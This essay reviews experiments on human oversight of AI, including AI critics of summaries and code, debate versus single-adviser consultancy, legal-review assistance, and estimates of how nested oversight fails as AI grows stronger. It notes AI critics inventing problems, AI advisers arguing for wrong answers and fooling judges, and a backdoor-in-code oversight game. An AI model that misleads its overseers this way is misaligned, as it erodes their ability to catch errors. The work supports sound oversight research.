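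Developers can test an AI judge by giving people some of the same items and comparing the verdicts. But a serious decline in the judge's accuracy can easily go unnoticed in a small sample. Among 100 objections from the critic example, only about 14 are correct. If the AI judge recognised 85% of correct objections instead of 95%, it would miss about two of the 14 instead of one, a difference that could easily be chance. Across a full day's 160 correct objections, it would miss 24 instead of eight.

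A sample of 1,000 objections would contain about 140 correct ones and take 100 hours to check. A developer that did this every month would spend 1,200 hours a year, compared with more than 41,000 if people checked every objection. Even with regular audits, an AI judge could save most of the human time. But people can't use these audits to find mistakes they would make themselves.

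## Experiments on people judging with AI help

An audit can show that an AI judge disagrees with people, but sometimes the people are wrong. Researchers measure how often by giving people questions with known answers, providing AI help and counting the correct verdicts. People with good AI help should get more verdicts right than they would by judging alone or by accepting whatever the AI says. The time they take also matters, but that figure is often missing or hard to work out.

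### Critics and the faults people find

Saunders and colleagues asked paid labellers to list every fault they could find in summaries of stories and articles. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight objections from an AI critic, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. Some of the summaries contained a fault that another labeller had planted and tried to make hard to notice. Labellers who saw the objections found the planted fault 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those working alone.

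Labellers assisted by the critic listed more objections per summary, but the share that were valid hardly changed, at 71% with the critic and 73% without. Valid objections rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, so invalid ones must have risen from about 0.23 to 0.39. Whoever checks the lists therefore has about 70% more false objections to reject.

Labellers took about as long with the critic as without it, apart from the extra minutes they spent writing down more faults. If total time had stayed the same, the time per valid fault would have fallen by about a third. The labellers had no time limit and were instructed to be thorough.

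OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* tested CriticGPT, an AI code reviewer, on short programs. The human reviewers were contractors with a median of five years' experience in the programming language. CriticGPT found many more planted bugs than they did, but it also invented more problems. Contractors who started from its review wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, and their reviews contained fewer invented problems and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own.

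Writing a review took a median of about 50 minutes. The main text does not compare the times with and without CriticGPT, so it is unclear whether the better reviews took longer.

The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first contractor had rated flawless. When the critic flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without a critique, a second contractor gave a similarly low rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. People therefore had to check about four flagged problems to find a serious fault, compared with about 17 answers without the critic. Some of the other flagged problems may have been real but minor, and seeing a critique may make people more likely to lower a rating. Still, this test is closer to an overseer's normal work than one in which every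 program has a planted bug.

### How much should a critic say?

A critique that lists more problems is more likely to include the real bug, and also more likely to include an invented one. To control this, OpenAI's researchers generated 28 possible critiques of each answer and chose the one with the highest total:

**total = predicted quality + (bonus × number of passages criticised)**

Suppose one critique flags two passages and has a predicted quality of 1.0, while another flags five and has a predicted quality of 0.4. With a bonus of 0.1 for each passage, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the shorter critique scores higher. With a bonus of 0.3, the totals are 1.6 and 1.9, so the longer one does. Raising the bonus therefore leads to more flagged passages, just as lowering the threshold for a sepsis alert leads to more alerts.

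The study does not determine which setting is best for training AI systems, because that would require a separate, expensive training run for each setting. A simple rule for a single objection is to show it if the chance that it is right, multiplied by the time saved by catching the bug, exceeds the time needed to check it. If checking takes five minutes and catching the bug saves two hours later, any objection with more than about a 4% chance of being right is worth showing. In practice, the cut-off should be higher to avoid alert fatigue.

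Contractors working with CriticGPT did better than CriticGPT alone could at any setting of the bonus, partly because they deleted its false comments. The comparison does not count the time this takes.

### Questioning a single assistant

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments in which people could question a chat assistant before choosing an answer. Five people answered exam questions on specialised subjects. Five others answered questions about stories of about 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that was too short for reading a whole story. The researchers left out one person from each group who did better alone than the AI did.

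| Share of correct answers | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57% | 49% |
| AI alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| Person with AI | 75% | 77% |

For the stories, the time limit was the same with and without the assistant. If people used all of it in both cases, they got about 58% more correct answers per hour with the assistant. For the exam questions, the study describes effort by conversation length, which averaged 10.9 turns, rather than in minutes.

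In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed these data and found that people were less likely to get an exam question right if they had talked to the assistant for more than one turn. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations. People may also have done well by answering the questions they knew and accepting the AI's answer to the rest. This works when people know things the AI doesn't, even if they can't recognise its mistakes.

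Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on topics that few people know well: contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right, and it was right 75% of the time.

In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each, spending about seven minutes on each. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after they talked to GPT-3.5, but they would have done better by copying its original answers. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both sides. This half did better than the others on questions the AI had got wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly higher.

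In the second experiment, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answer to each of 48 questions and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it. Ten more people who did the research without seeing any AI answer also averaged 73%.

The 106 freelancers spent roughly 1,700 hours in total, and would have been at least as accurate if they had accepted every answer immediately. Their research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. For example, someone who looks up three details in an answer and finds them all correct may start to trust its wrong conclusion.

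A better list might have helped, since experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions on this one were likely to be useful. Who does the judging may also matter more than the help they get. Of the ten people without AI, two scored 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106, and two others scored only 50% and 58%.

### Debates with human judges

Experiments on debate usually compare it with *consultancy*, in which the judge hears from one adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), 19 people, many from a university debating team, argued and judged questions about science-fiction stories. The judges saw only the arguments and short quotations from the stories. Some sessions used GPT-4 as the debater or adviser instead of a person.

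*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar questions with AI debaters and 21 judges selected from 30 recruits. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments, with 507 people in total, on little-known scientific and technological developments. Each person judged one question, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater. The researchers arranged the groups so that about half the judges started with a false belief about the topic.

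| | Human debaters, 2023 | AI debaters, 2023 | AI debaters, 2024 | AI debaters, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without help | near 50% | near 50% | 60% | 41% before debate, 51% before consultancy |
| With one adviser | 74% | 80% | 78% | 49% |
| With debate | 84% | 78% | 88% | 58% |
| Length of debate | 2.7 rounds on average | 3.8 rounds on average | 3 rounds, up to 900 words | 3 rounds, up to about 600 words |

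The 2026 debates improved judges' accuracy by 16 percentage points, but only to eight points above chance. Their final accuracy was nine points higher than the consultancy group's, but the published percentages imply groups of only 92 and 80 people, so that gap could easily be random variation. The experiment is good evidence that debate corrected some false beliefs, but weaker evidence that debate works better than a single adviser.

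Khan's judges may have done better because software had checked the debaters' quotations against the story, so the judges could trust the quotations and only had to decide what they meant.

Carro and colleagues also tried combining several judges. Votes weighted by confidence were right 65% of the time. Letting judges discuss the question for three to ten minutes after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63% before the discussion and 62% after. The paper's main text does not give the minutes per verdict, but if three people vote and each takes as long as a single judge, each correct verdict takes about 2.6 times as much human time as with one judge.

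AI judges gained less from debate than people did. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop could be due to chance. These models had no special training as judges, so an AI judge trained on thousands of human verdicts might do better.

### How long a correct verdict takes

Khan and colleagues report over 1,000 hours of judging for 6,476 verdicts, or at least nine minutes each. Debate raised accuracy from 60% unaided to 88%, so each additional correct answer took about 33 minutes of judging. This figure is rough because the nine minutes is an average over several versions of the experiment. In some versions, judges could ask the debaters questions, but they were no more accurate than judges who only read a finished debate. Leaving out the questions would save time with no apparent loss of accuracy.

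Human judges may need to see more of a debate than AI judges do. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debate with AI judges. According to the researchers' post *When does debate help a weak judge?*, most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and removing the later rebuttals hardly changed the results. In a third of the mistaken verdicts in Michael's human debates, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing their mind, so neither debater could respond to the judge's final reasoning.

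Michael and colleagues also charged judges for taking longer:

**score = log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds**

A judge who says 50% at the start and stops scores −1. Judges averaged −0.89 for debates between people but −1.20 for debates between AI systems, even though they were right in 78% of the AI debates. The paper attributes this to the penalty for extra rounds, but the debates averaged fewer than four rounds, so the penalty can explain at most about 0.2 points. Confident mistakes lower the score much more. A judge who always claims to be 95% sure and is right 78% of the time scores −1.01 before any penalty for rounds. If an organisation acts on how sure its reviewers say they are, overconfidence can cancel much of the value of their correct verdicts.

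Worledge and colleagues measured time more directly, by having law students check debt cases with and without an AI assistant. Without it, the students took about 49 seconds per legal requirement and were right 88% of the time, which works out to 56 seconds per correct decision. With it, they took 39 seconds per correct decision, or 30% less.

The assistant also reduced the students' own false objections. In 204 reviews of whether the file properly documented the date of the last payment, 32 cases had a defect. The published rates imply that unaided students wrongly objected about 42 times and missed three defects. With the assistant, they wrongly objected about 23 times and missed one.

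Testing the assistant also took about 130 hours of human review. To establish the correct answers for 188 cases, at least three people reviewed each case, spending an average of 14 minutes per review. If the assistant saved court attorneys a minute per case, the court would need about 8,000 cases, or three months of requests, to recover that time.

### When the AI is much stronger than its overseer

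*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) used games between AI systems to estimate how oversight changes as the gap in ability between overseer and overseen grows. It measures ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about ten points out of eleven. In *nested* oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still.

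With a gap of 400 points, the estimated chance that such oversight succeeds was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia (a party game about identifying liars), 10.0% for a game about backdoors in code, and 9.4% for a wargame. The chances fall further for stronger systems.

These figures do not include human judges or their time. But if they are roughly right, people would need some way to check the first model in the chain and also the later ones, whose work is hardest to judge.

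### From the laboratory to a working day

In most of these experiments, the answer or argument that people judge is wrong between a quarter and half of the time. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also used a balanced set of true and false claims, about COVID-19. Overseers at work usually see far fewer errors, so even a fairly good judge can do more harm by rejecting correct answers than good by catching wrong ones.

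Suppose a share *p* of answers is wrong, and the judge rejects a share *s* of the wrong answers and a share *f* of the correct ones. If both kinds of mistake are equally costly, judging is better than accepting everything only if:

**ps > (1 − p)f**

Khan's judges were right 88% of the time with debate. If they were equally accurate on correct and wrong answers, *s* would be 0.88 and *f* would be 0.12, and judging would help only if more than 12% of answers were wrong. With 2% wrong, the judge would catch about 18 bad answers in 1,000 and reject about 118 good ones. Judging could still be worthwhile if missing an error is at least seven times as bad as rejecting a good answer, as it may well be in medicine or computer security.

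An organisation could also act only on confident verdicts. When Khan and colleagues dropped verdicts with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the verdicts remained, and 94% of those were right. In Carro's experiments, keeping only verdicts with at least 85% confidence raised accuracy to 75% but left 72% of the questions for someone else to settle.

Short sessions probably overstate how well people would judge at work. Carro's participants judged one question each, and the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues took about half an hour, not counting training and tests. Neither experiment was long enough to show the kind of decline Anthropic found among its testers, who refused far fewer dangerous commands after 50 or more other requests.

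Deadlines could make AI help either more or less valuable. Worledge's students could take more than twice as long per case as court attorneys do. Attorneys in a hurry may miss more when working unaided, so an assistant could help them more. Bowman's assistant helped a great deal when people had no time to read the story. But if attorneys already use all the time they have, the assistant may improve their decisions without saving time.

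The experiments made judging harder than it is at work in several ways. OpenAI asked contractors to plant bugs that a critic would miss in at least one of three attempts. Khan and Michael hid the story from the judge, whereas a code reviewer can open the program and often knows it well. Most of the studies also used models from 2022 to 2024, and a better critic should find more real faults for the same number of false objections.

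However, more capable AI can be harder to check. When Khan and colleagues made the AI systems more persuasive, AI judges became more accurate with debate but less accurate with a single adviser. In Michael's experiment, a lone human adviser arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. Stronger AI is therefore more likely to help a judge who also hears the other side.

People may also lose one of their best ways to catch mistakes if models make fewer careless ones but give consistent answers that support the rest. In Recchia's first experiment, participants gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where GPT-3.5's original answer was wrong. In 40 of those 72, they had noticed contradictions in its answers, pieced together the right answer from its replies to different questions, or both.

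A more realistic experiment would give working reviewers their normal queue, plant known errors in 2% of the items, give AI help to a random group of the reviewers, and record the time they all spend. Each group would have to review 5,000 items to encounter 100 planted errors. At six minutes per item, that is 500 hours per group, which helps explain why researchers prefer short sessions with balanced questions.
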